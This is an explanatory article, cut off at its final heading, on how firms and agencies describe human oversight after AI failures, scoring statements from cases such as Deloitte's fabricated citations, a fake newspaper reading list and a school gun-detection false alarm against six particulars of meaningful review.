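# Claims of human oversight after AI failures, and what they commit anyone to

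## What a claim of human oversight says and what it leaves open

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that a person monitors, checks, approves or can stop what the system does. Companies and public agencies write it into their procedures, and legislators require it for some uses. When an AI system fails, the organisation responsible often says publicly that a human was in the loop, that a human made the final decision, or that humans will look more closely from now on. These statements are short and usually hard to check.

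In an invented example, a bank's fraud-detection software freezes the accounts of several hundred honest customers, and the bank's spokesperson tells newspapers, "A trained professional reviews every alert." The statement would be true if an investigator with ten years' experience in payment fraud spent 15 minutes on each customer's file and released the account when the software was wrong. It would also be true if a contractor with one afternoon of training clicked through 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or one every 72 seconds. It would be true if the reviewer saw only a risk score, or could add a comment but not release the account, or read the alerts the morning after the freeze. It would also be true however many frauds the software missed, because a missed fraud raises no alert for anyone to review.

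The usual terms do little to clarify a claim of human oversight, because few writers use them strictly. In strict usage, a human is in the loop when a person must approve each output before it takes effect, on the loop when the person only watches and may intervene, and out of the loop when the system runs without direct human intervention. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition that only requires human input in the process "at some level", and they call it practically meaningless. They trace part of the trouble to the metaphor. In robotics there is an actual loop, in which signals run from sensors to a controller and instructions run back. A colleague who is kept "in the loop" merely gets information and isn't expected to act. A claim about an AI system can therefore suggest control in the robotics sense when the person's role is closer to the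 colleague's.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) divide human roles more sharply. They model the machine as a program that pauses at certain steps for a person to answer a question, then continues with the answer. A question counts as "real" only if different answers can send the program down paths with different sets of possible outputs, and the power to halt everything does not count. If there are no real questions, the person is doing "trivial monitoring" and can only let the machine finish or stop it. If there is exactly one, and the answer becomes the output, the person performs an "endpoint action". More than one makes an "involved interaction". In their example, a route planner might show the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work out the journey with the driver from the start. An analyst at the bank who can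 only confirm or block a freeze is in the loop in the strict sense, because nothing happens without approval, but is a trivial monitor in this scheme. Chiodo and colleagues still regard the power to stop a machine as a crucial safety role.

The word "oversight" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either supervision or a mistake. In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken ran an AI-generated fact box that got an author's books and prizes wrong. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases for the trade magazine Press Gazette, reproduces the correction. The editors wrote that their procedures "always require human control and approval", and in the next sentence that "due to a regrettable error" this control "was not carried out properly". Describing the failure of oversight as a mistake protects the reputation of the procedures. The correction's wording suggests a poor check,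 but the editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, told a reporter that nobody had fact-checked the box after an AI tool produced it.

### Four uses, and what each commits a speaker to

Organisations use claims of human oversight to describe what happened, to give an ongoing assurance, to attribute a failure to a human user, and to promise more review. Listeners can fairly hold the speaker to something different in each case.

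The philosopher Robert Brandom argues that whoever asserts something takes on a duty to justify it if challenged, and licenses others to repeat it, reason from it and refer any challenge back to the original speaker. So a reporter who prints the bank's sentence may refer a doubting reader to the bank, which must then answer with evidence such as staff lists, training records or a log of reviews. But the bank has to justify only what it asserted, so a log of the contractor's 400 clicks would meet that duty just as well as the investigator's case notes. The vague wording leaves the bank with less to justify, and readers who picture the investigator believe more than the bank has undertaken to defend.

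A claim of human oversight is easiest to pin down when it describes what happened. In 2025 a lawyer for Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had to explain a false citation in a court case. Claude had got the citation wrong while formatting it, and according to Fortune (2025) the lawyer, Dukanovic, stated that a "manual citation check did not catch that error". This commits Dukanovic to saying that somebody checked the citations by hand and missed the error, but not that the check was any good. A judge could ask who did the check and what they checked the citations against.

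Standing assurances cover more, including cases nobody has looked at yet, so a single unreviewed alert makes a claim about "every alert" false. Politiken's editors avoided this risk by describing what their procedures require, which stays true even if everyone ignores the procedures. An assurance about what staff actually do is riskier. Ventures Media, which publishes Elle and Marie Claire in Belgium, put a notice on AI-generated articles stating that the editorial team had "reviewed and edited" them. Tobitt also quotes a company executive who told the broadcaster VRT that the publisher was generating articles that "have not been editorially reviewed". One of the two statements was false, unless the executive meant other articles or the editors went back over these ones afterwards.

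Blaming a user also commits the speaker to the claim that the user could have caught the error, though speakers seldom spell this out. After The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of a Canadian politician's views as if it were a quotation, its editors wrote: "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the AI tool returned." They meant both that no adequate check took place, which is a factual claim, and that the check was the reporter's job, which is a judgement. That judgement presupposes that the reporter could have done the check, because people are not at fault for failing to do the impossible. Anyone who blames a reviewer should therefore be ready to show that the reviewer had the means to find the error. This is easy to show for a reporter who could look up a public speech, but not for the bank's contractor, who had 72 seconds and a risk score.

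A promise concerns the speaker's own future conduct and creates a new obligation. How much it binds in practice depends on whether anyone could tell if the speaker broke it. After the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland published an article with quotations that were probably fabricated, its editor wrote that the journal was "urgently reviewing our editorial processes". A single meeting would be enough to fulfil that commitment. The Ottawa Citizen, which had run opinion pieces by a writer who does not seem to exist, adopted rules requiring new contributors to live in Ottawa or often spend time there, and to meet a staff journalist in person and pose for a photo. Any new contributor could report whether the Citizen follows these rules.

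English and American courts distinguish puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, from a representation of fact, which can make the speaker liable if it is false and someone is harmed by relying on it. "We take oversight extremely seriously" would be puffery in almost any setting. "A trained professional reviews every alert" describes something that either happens or does not, so a court could treat it as a representation. Small details can affect how a court classifies a statement. In the English case of Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company (1893), the makers of an influenza remedy argued that the £100 reward in their advertisement was a mere puff. They lost, partly because the advertisement also said they had deposited £1,000 at a bank to show they were sincere. A literally true statement can also count as a misrepresentation if it misleads by omission.

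### The six particulars

What the bank's sentence leaves out comes down to six particulars: who reviewed, with what competence, in how much time, with what information and with what authority, and who answers for errors. A version that supplies them all might run:

> "Before the software freezes any account, one of our eleven fraud analysts reviews the alert. Each analyst has worked in payment fraud for at least two years and passes a yearly test on old cases, including cases the software got wrong. The analyst sees the customer's full payment history and the reasons for the alert, spends nine minutes on it on average, and can block the freeze without asking anyone. The head of fraud operations, Maria Lund, answers for every wrongful freeze."

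This is much riskier for a bank to publish, because outsiders can check it, partly by testing whether its own figures are consistent. Eleven analysts who spend nine minutes on each alert can review fewer than 600 alerts in an eight-hour day, so if the software raises 5,000 a day, something in the statement is false.

An investigator who finds out who did the review knows whom to question, and sometimes learns that nobody was really on duty. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation must designate and train people. They drew up a template for documenting oversight arrangements. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

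A reviewer needs both competence and time, because agreeing with a machine is quicker than checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong, or to miss problems that the system did not flag. Experimenters have measured it in many settings, and it means that a human reviewer may add less than an independent judgment would. An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest describes the result as "a single point of failure disguised as a dual-verification system", and adds that people get worse at spotting anomalies when they watch passively for long periods. A reviewer therefore needs to know the subject and where the software tends to go wrong, and needs enough time on each case to use that knowledge.

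Outsiders can easily overlook what information a reviewer had, because they cannot see the reviewer's screen. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank. That second tank stayed full, and the operators, believing there was too much water, shut off the pumps that were still helping. They were present and they intervened, but they misjudged the water level, and Elish judges that they lacked sufficient information or authority to correct the problem. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with people supervising swarms of robots in emergencies, recommends logging both each decision an operator approves and what the operator could see when approving it.

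A reviewer without authority cannot stop anything, however much time they have. That authority must also cover what the organisation finally sends out. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* raises the case of a reviewer who finds and corrects an AI error, after which the organisation sends out the uncorrected version anyway. Formal authority is not quite enough either. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) includes incentives and organisational protection among the things a reviewer needs. An analyst who loses a bonus for every blocked freeze may have the power to block and rarely use it, and readers could not tell this from the bank's longer statement.

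Finally, somebody has to answer for errors. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that organisations name who is responsible for the safety of the whole deployed system. Otherwise, the question first comes up after an accident, when everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else and the reviewer named in the log is the easiest person to find.

### What critics call it when the particulars are missing

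Elish calls that outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, and the technology appears sound. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew misread the situation. American news reports led with the pilots. A typical one mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model. Elish also notes that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Under that standard, if the handover itself is the problem, only the pilot can officially have failed.

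For that reason Elish insists that a crumple zone is more than a scapegoat. The way the job is set up can shift blame onto the operator even if nobody intends it. This doesn't happen after every accident. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was blamed, and Elish notes that months of inquiry had come before the publicity. Crumple zones tend to form right after a well-publicised accident, which is also when companies write their statements. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* extends the idea to rubber-stamping, with the example of an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category they had no means to check. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with older industrial disasters, treats "human in the loop" as a way of shifting liability to users and contractors.

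Claims of human oversight can be "humanwashing," a term Wilson and colleagues define by analogy with greenwashing. Writers and promoters choose words that put a system in the best possible light and leave out uncomfortable facts about it. Wilson and colleagues build on the work of Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, who criticizes oversight policies for assuming that people can oversee algorithms effectively. They advise readers to ask what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If there is no evident effect, they write, the claim is likely to be humanwashing.

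Kasneci and Kasneci focus on the arrangement behind the words, using "fictional human oversight" for an ostensibly supervised system whose reviewer "lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment". Flattering language often accompanies fictional oversight, but one can occur without the other. If the bank really employed the ten-year investigator, its short sentence would be a poor description of genuine oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci also give a reason to apply Wilson and colleagues' test with some care. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be inattentive, or may be checking a system that is nearly always right, and the approval rate alone is not enough to tell which. They propose, among other measures, planting errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewer catches.

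### When naming a human is right

A good reply to all this is that a human ought to answer for what an AI system does, and an organisation that names one is doing what accountability demands. Elish concedes that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in any way that serves justice. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a review of the field, makes it a principle that nobody may shift accountability to the AI itself. The opposite evasion, blaming the AI, is fairly common. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) criticises the industry's habit of blaming its models for operating within parameters that its own staff set. The law firm Sidley reports an American ruling that the government could not escape liability "by scapegoating ChatGPT", a tool it had chosen.

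The reply is right, but it leaves open which human was responsible. Indicator's *35 notable AI fails from 2025* observes that AI failures are fundamentally human failures, and that the person responsible might be an author of the training data, a developer or a user. Elish notes that in practice "human error" nearly always means the operator's error, rarely the designer's. The six particulars help distinguish the cases by showing what the named person could have done. In April 2026 the Mississippi Free Press found that it had published an AI-written column by an author who was not who they claimed to be, and its opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, told readers that "the mistake was mine". Edwards had the authority to reject the column, and the author's email signature carried social media links that proved dead or nonexistent when he finally checked them. A bank that blamed its contractor would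 also be naming a human, but one who had only 72 seconds and a risk score to work with.

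## What firms and agencies say after a failure

No one keeps a complete record of what organisations say when their AI systems fail. The closest thing is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports on harms and near-harms. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the whole database as of 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted the incidents by who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Since 2023, the database's editors have used a "response" tag for reports that contain a public, official response from an entity allegedly responsible for the system. The tag appeared on 163 reports across 48 incidents, and Richards and colleagues reviewed all 638 reports on those incidents to see what the tag covered.

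Only five of the 163 met the editors' own definition, so 97% did not. (One sentence in the paper gives the total as 64, but its discussion gives 163, and only 163 fits the 97%.) Many of the others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators. Some were quotations from organisations that spoke only because a journalist or regulator had asked. The definition excludes these, so the 97% does not measure how many organisations stayed silent. The few that came forward included Microsoft, with a blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began tweeting racist comments within a day of its release, and the company behind a security robot that had collided with a toddler. They said they intended to learn, but Richards and colleagues found nothing in their statements about what they were learning or would do differently.

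The database holds only incidents that the press reported and someone then submitted, so it favours surprising and controversial cases. Nearly all the reports are in English, and a handful of people, mostly current or former editors of the database, submitted hundreds each. Richards and colleagues therefore compare similar incidents with and without responses, and make no claims about AI failures in general. The database also tends to miss errors that human reviewers catch in time, because these usually cause no harm and don't make the news.

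Organisations that commented when asked often blamed a third party or the user. In 2023 Sports Illustrated was accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names. A spokesperson for its publisher said the supplier had given an assurance that all the articles were "written and edited by humans". This commits the publisher only to having received the assurance, and would be true even if a machine had written every word. A model for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson said customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model to their specific practice". Of the six particulars, this claim concerns the hospitals' authority. It does not establish whether they had the information they needed to use that authority, such as the model's real error rate.

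### Reviews that missed the error

The consulting firm Deloitte has left an unusually full record of statements about a single failure. In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report by Deloitte on the computer system behind its welfare penalties. Fortune (2025) reported that it contained references to academic papers that do not exist and a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. The firm said publicly that it "stands by our work and the findings", according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. Its Canadian counterpart responded the same way that November to reports of invented citations in a health staffing plan for a provincial government, according to Canadian Accountant.

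Deloitte said more in confidential letters, which became public through freedom-of-information requests and Parliament. On 2 September Deloitte (2025) told Australia's Department of Finance that its staff had used generative AI to shorten a case summary and format citations. The firm wrote that everyone on the team had received training, including on the importance of reviewing all outputs against source materials. It said the output "was subject to review", and "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified". Outsiders can check part of this account because letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), which had commissioned the report, include the press enquiry that exposed the errors. Five pages of the report cited a book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that it does not exist. Whoever reviewed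 that reference either didn't check it against the book or failed to find the book and left the citation in.

Deloitte's account changed six weeks later. In an apology dated 14 October 2025, its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, accepted responsibility and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". In September the firm had described a review that followed its training and policies. Both accounts could be true if staff reviewed the output but skipped steps the policies required. Deloitte did not say which processes were not followed. An unnamed source in an Australian Financial Review article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, said that an internal review had linked the problems to human error and reached no conclusion on whether anyone had misused AI tools. But the September letter had already attributed the false citations to the use of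 AI tools.

South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 with invented sources in its reference list. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it 16 days later. In a statement reprinted in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that "AI-generated citations were included without proper verification". He said the lapse showed why "vigilant human oversight" is critical, and promised "consequence management" for "those responsible for drafting and quality assurance". Polity (2026) reported that in May he said internal checks had not flagged the problem, and called the lapse a "massive oversight". It is hard to tell from his statements whether officials checked the references badly or not at all. Cabinet had also approved the policy on 25 March, according to TechCentral. The department suspended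 two officials but did not name them.

At about the same time, the country's Department of Home Affairs found fabricated sources in its own white paper on citizenship and immigration, and it was more specific about the staff involved. BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* reports that the department announced the suspension of a chief director in the relevant unit and a director involved in the drafting. It also appointed two law firms to run the disciplinary process and review past policy documents.

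Deloitte and Malatsi chose phrases that mention a check but not who did it or should have done it: output "was subject to review", processes "were not followed", and citations "were included without proper verification".

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, examined his records. An AI tool called Annie had produced a summary at about the time he went to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary wrongly listed type 2 diabetes and probable angina, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". Dr Matthew Noble, speaking for the National Health Service (NHS), called this a "one-off case of human error". He said a medical summariser, whose job is to enter incoming documents into patients' records, had spotted the mistake but got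 distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version rather than the updated version".

Noble's explanation covers who did the check, what they noticed and how the correction got lost, and the practice could confirm much of it if its software keeps old drafts. Two of his other claims are weaker. He called the error a "one-off", which is a claim about all the other summaries the practice has filed, but the practice had not found this error itself. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test, after the screening invitation had gone out. Healthwatch England, the patient watchdog, has since warned that patients are often the ones who notice AI errors in their records, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. The other weaker claim is Noble's assurance that every document "requires review by a human before being actioned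 and filed". Nolan reports that the rules for tools in Annie's class require review by a clinician, and Noble did not say whether the summariser was a clinician. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

### A check that everyone left to someone else

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a supplement called "Heat Index" with a summer reading list of 15 books, most of which do not exist. Four parties then explained their part in it.

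The freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, took all the blame. "I am completely at fault here," he wrote in a Facebook post quoted by PEN America. King Features, the syndicator that sold the supplement, also blamed him. In a statement carried in Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*, it said that a freelancer had "used AI in its story development without disclosing the use of AI", in violation of a strict policy, and that it was ending the relationship. Victor Lim, a spokesman for Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, said that nobody had reviewed the section. He said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that inserts from King Features had never had an editorial review there, and that "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this". The Inquirer's publisher, Lisa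 Hughes, said that its newsroom had no part in producing syndicated features.

None of them said who had edited the list. Bauder (2025) noted in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that it was not clear who at King Features had that responsibility. Buscaglia had put the package together in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), so King Features and its customers had about three months to look up some of the titles. Gaube and colleagues identified the same risk in their hiring system, where each of two overseers might leave the job to the other, though here the overseers worked for different companies. King Features blamed the writer for a failure to disclose, but it did not say what its editors would have done with the disclosure or whether any editor had read the piece.

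Lim's statement is clearer than the other three because it is unflattering to his employer. He said that there had been no review and explained the false assumption behind this. The promise that followed was vaguer, saying only that the company was updating its policy to "require internal editorial oversight over content like this". One editor could meet that requirement by looking at the content briefly.

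### Arrests that police attributed to officers' judgement

Richards and colleagues found only one response to the incidents in which governments had harmed the public. It concerned the Detroit police's use of facial recognition, after three false arrests. Two other police forces made statements about similar arrests in 2026.

On 8 January 2026 police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary committed 100 miles from where he was at the time. Facial recognition software had matched him to a suspect on CCTV. Thames Valley Police said in a statement quoted by LADbible that the arrest was based on "the investigating officers' own visual assessment". But the force had also written to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, which calls the combination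 confusing.

The two explanations are compatible, but that doesn't help the force. The software searches about 19 million mugshots for faces that resemble the suspect's, so an officer who compares the two pictures is starting with a lookalike. The officer makes their own assessment, but it isn't independent of the match. If the software produces more false matches for one ethnic group, officers will get more wrong candidates from that group to approve. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that research for the Home Office found false positives, at certain settings, for 4.0% of Asian faces and 0.04% of white ones. The officers who eventually interviewed Choudhury laughed at how little he looked like the suspect.

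Police in Fargo, North Dakota, made a stronger claim. In July 2025 Angela Lipps was arrested in Tennessee on a Fargo warrant for bank fraud, more than 1,000 miles from the crimes. Fargo's police said that investigators had used another agency's facial recognition and also taken "additional investigative steps independent of AI to assist in identification", KEYT reported. One of these steps seems to have been a comparison by a detective, who wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, according to PPC Land. It also reports that nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest. If the detective was comparing the suspect with a face that the software had supplied, that step depended on the AI as much as the one in England did. Checking where Lipps had been would not have depended on it. KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave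 Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026) quotes a statement from her lawyers, who say they have seen no sign that officers tried to find out whether she had been in North Dakota.

The department was more specific about future cases. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists the five requirements of a temporary directive. For example, only the criminal investigation division may use the technology, and unit commanders must approve each case beforehand and track every submission. None of the five covers how officers should check a match. The Fargo Police Department's new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), restricts searches for unknown suspects to serious crimes in which other attempts at identification have failed. That should reduce the number of searches, but matches will tend to come in cases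 where officers have little other evidence to check them against.

### How ten statements score on the six particulars

The table covers ten statements from these seven cases. "Yes" means an outsider could identify and check the answer from the speaker's words. "Partly" means the speaker addressed the point vaguely or by implication.

| Statement | Who reviewed | Competence | Time | Information | Authority | Who answers |
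|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte to Department of Finance, 2 September 2025 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Deloitte to its client department, 26 September 2025 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Deloitte chief executive's apology, 14 October 2025 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| King Features, May 2025 | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Chicago Public Media, May 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly |
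| Dr Noble on the London record, July 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Thames Valley Police, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Fargo police, March 2026 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| South African communications minister, April 2026 | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| South African Department of Home Affairs, 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |

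Several of these scores are debatable. Chicago Public Media gets a "Yes" for who reviewed because "nobody" is a complete answer. Its other scores depend on the oversight it promised, and Lim gave no details of that. King Features gets partial credit for information because, if its statement is true, its editors did not know that AI had produced the list. Noble's word "distracted" describes the summariser's attention, but readers still can't tell whether the practice allows ten minutes for a document or one. Deloitte gets only half credit for competence. Its staff were trained to use AI, but a reviewer also needs to know the legal literature to suspect an unfamiliar title.

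On 26 September Deloitte wrote that its Chief Risk Officer had directed a new review of the whole report, and that the corrections did not affect the findings. That partly identifies the reviewer, but not who would be responsible if the new review had also missed something. The last column of the table records where a speaker placed responsibility, whether or not it belongs there, so King Features gets a "Yes" for dropping its freelancer.

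No organisation said how long a reviewer had. The only remark about time in any of the seven cases came from Buscaglia, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "I should have taken more time." Three of the ten speakers partly addressed the reviewer's competence, and the other seven did not address it. None fully described what the reviewer could see. However, eight said at least partly who reviewed, and seven said at least partly who answers for the error. Readers of these statements can therefore often find somebody to blame, but can seldom judge whether that person had a fair chance of catching the mistake. These conditions favour what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

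These ten statements are an illustrative sample, so the counts are not estimates of rates. The cases all made the news, the speakers' words are available in English, and three of the statements come from one firm. Another scorer could reasonably change several cells, but none in the time column.

### Why the statements say so little

One reason organisations say little in the first days after a failure is that they may not know what happened. The Sun-Times admitted that it had "work to be done to provide more answers" and promised updates. Organisations that say more risk being wrong, as Deloitte was. On 22 August, the day of the press enquiry, the firm told the employment department that the problems were "limited to the footnotes and reference list only", according to HRD, but the fabricated court quotation came to light later. On 2 September it told the Department of Finance that the employment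 department knew the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that nobody had told her department that generative AI had caused them, and Deloitte withdrew the claim on 12 September.

An organisation should know more as its inquiry goes on, though. Gorton's apology came more than seven weeks after the press enquiry and gave fewer details than the letter of 2 September. In Fargo, some facts did take months to emerge. MPR News (2026) reports that police chief Dave Zibolski learned something about the search only the week before his March press conference, and then sent the surveillance photos to the state database that he said officers should have used from the start. But an organisation doesn't need an inquiry to find out how many people it assigns to a review and what it has taught them, because it can check its own rosters and training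 records.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold names. The Australian departments blacked out the names of Deloitte's staff in the letters they released, and a junior employee whose name gets out may suffer for years. Buscaglia wrote that he was not sure his career would recover. But a statement can describe someone's job without naming them. Noble gave the summariser's role and the exact mistake without identifying anyone, and Home Affairs gave its officials' ranks. Privacy also doesn't explain why no organisation stated the minutes spent on each case.

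The legal reason fits more of the omissions. Zibolski apologised for any effect on the community's trust but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still active. Choudhury is seeking damages from Thames Valley Police for false imprisonment, among other claims, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. English law requires an arresting officer to have reasonable grounds for suspicion, so a statement that stresses the officers' own assessment also suits the force's defence. Deloitte argued in its September letter that the errors had no material adverse impact, while the Department of Finance was considering whether they counted as a "Significant Event" under the contract between them.

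An admission can cost a firm money. When Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay A$97,587.11, she cited the quality of the report and the firm's admission that staff had not followed its policy on telling clients about AI. A week after news of the refund, Gorton made a much broader admission, that staff had not followed review and oversight processes.

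## Two claims of human control that investigators later examined

Investigators rarely examine an organisation's claim of human oversight. They did so after a false gun alert brought armed police to a school in Maryland in 2025, and after an American missile strike hit a school in Iran in 2026. A state inspector general published findings on the Maryland case. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry into the strike, so most of the public account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

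### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

In 2023, Baltimore County's public schools introduced Omnilert, software that searches security-camera images for guns. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the intended procedure. When the software finds an object that looks like a firearm, it sends an alert. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety then review the image and either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody should take further action. Principals and other staff also get the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". As written, the procedure puts a human in the loop in the strict sense, because the district doesn't call the police until a person has approved the alert.

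On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos. The software raised an alert at 7:04 pm. By 7:06 the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a liaison from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, who did not know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct. The first police arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Officers drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and searched him. "The first thing I was wondering was, was I about to die?" Allen told a local television station.

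Omnilert, which makes the software, said it regretted the incident. It also told CNN that the process "functioned as intended: to prioritize safety and awareness through rapid human verification" (CNN report, published by ABC7 as *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, 2025). The Baltimore Banner reported that school officials agreed the technology had worked as intended.

Omnilert's claim accurately describes the first two minutes, when people looked at the image quickly and reached the right answer. It is misleading only if "the process" includes what happened at 7:23, as most people would assume when a company is commenting on a boy in handcuffs. Omnilert also said the object was "later determined not to be a firearm", but the district's reviewers had cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the police arrived.

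The district's own account is much more informative. The district identifies the reviewers by job title, says they are trained, gives the time of the review to the minute and explains what they can do with an alert. That covers most of the six particulars, far more than Deloitte or the Fargo police provided. But the reviewers' correct decision didn't protect Allen, because although they could stop the official procedure, they couldn't prevent a colleague with the same alert from starting another one. Similarly, the medical summariser in London spotted the false diagnoses but then saved the uncorrected version.

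Part of the trouble is that the software alerts principals at the same time as the district's reviewers, so reviewers can cancel an alert only after it has gone out to principals. The district could send alerts to its reviewers alone and tell principals only about the ones they validate. That would leave a principal uninformed for a minute or two during a real attack, and a school may reasonably think this too dangerous. But if the alert goes to everyone at once, recipients have to be as likely to see a cancellation as the alert itself.

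### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and reported its findings in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office found that 15 people had received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. The principal got it as a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused to enlarge the image. The inspector general wrote that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone screen "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message".

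The principal told investigators about watching the video, trying to contact safety staff, talking to the police, and learning of the cancellation only after officers had cleared the grounds. The principal looked at the evidence and tried to reach the people whose job was to assess it, rather than simply obeying the machine, but did not see the cancellation in time. If the cancellation went to the same 15 people as the alert, ten police employees also had it while their colleagues were driving to the school.

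Investigators heard that administrators, principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not verify this because nobody gave them attendance logs. The report also said there had been only a few meetings about the alert system and no individual training. These questions about training matter for the principal, who needed to know that an alert on a phone was for information only and that any concern should go to the central safety office. They do not cast doubt on the three people who cancelled the alert, since cancelling it was correct.

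The district replied that the report "affirms the information we provided" after its internal review. That is fair for the timeline, but the district's October statement had also listed "comprehensive training" among its safety measures, and the inspector general could not confirm that principals had been trained. The district accepted the recommendations, which were to review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and hold training twice a year. It said it had already retrained all administrators and its police partners in November.

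The district's view of the principal also seems to have shifted. An early news report, which the police union FOP Lodge 4 reposted, drew on the school system's spokesperson and said that the principal had "followed protocol" by alerting the school's officer. Eight days after the incident, the district promised to ensure that all staff "fully understand and follow established protocols", which suggests that some staff had not. Without training records, it is hard to know which protocol the principal had learned. The principal is therefore a plausible example of Elish's moral crumple zone, but an imperfect one, because the cancellation had been available on the principal's phone for 11 minutes before the call to the school's officer.

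The inspector general's figures also show how much work the human reviewers were doing. The software had sent thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required anyone to notify the police. A reviewer who does the job properly will therefore cancel about 99 alerts in every 100. An override rate that high is good evidence that the reviewers are not rubber-stamping the software's output. It also means that the district depends on a very large number of cancellations reaching everyone who saw the alerts. If the software raised 3,000 alerts, for example, and a recipient overlooked and acted on just one cancellation in every 1,000, the police would still get about three needless calls. (The 1% isn't quite a measure of accuracy. A correct alert about a police officer's own gun wouldn't require a call either.)

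The company and the inspector general explained the software's error differently. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general wrote that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, and had not detected the bag as a threat. The cause matters to reviewers because shiny packaging and hand positions call for different kinds of caution.

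The inspector general also concluded that the software "did not show any bias", because it looks at moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. But a system that ignores race as an input can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, and the only way to find out is to count its errors. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that racial bias played a part. He has also asked whether the principal would have alerted anyone if Allen and his teammates had been white. A test of the software couldn't settle that question, because it concerns the principal's decision.

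### The students' lawsuit

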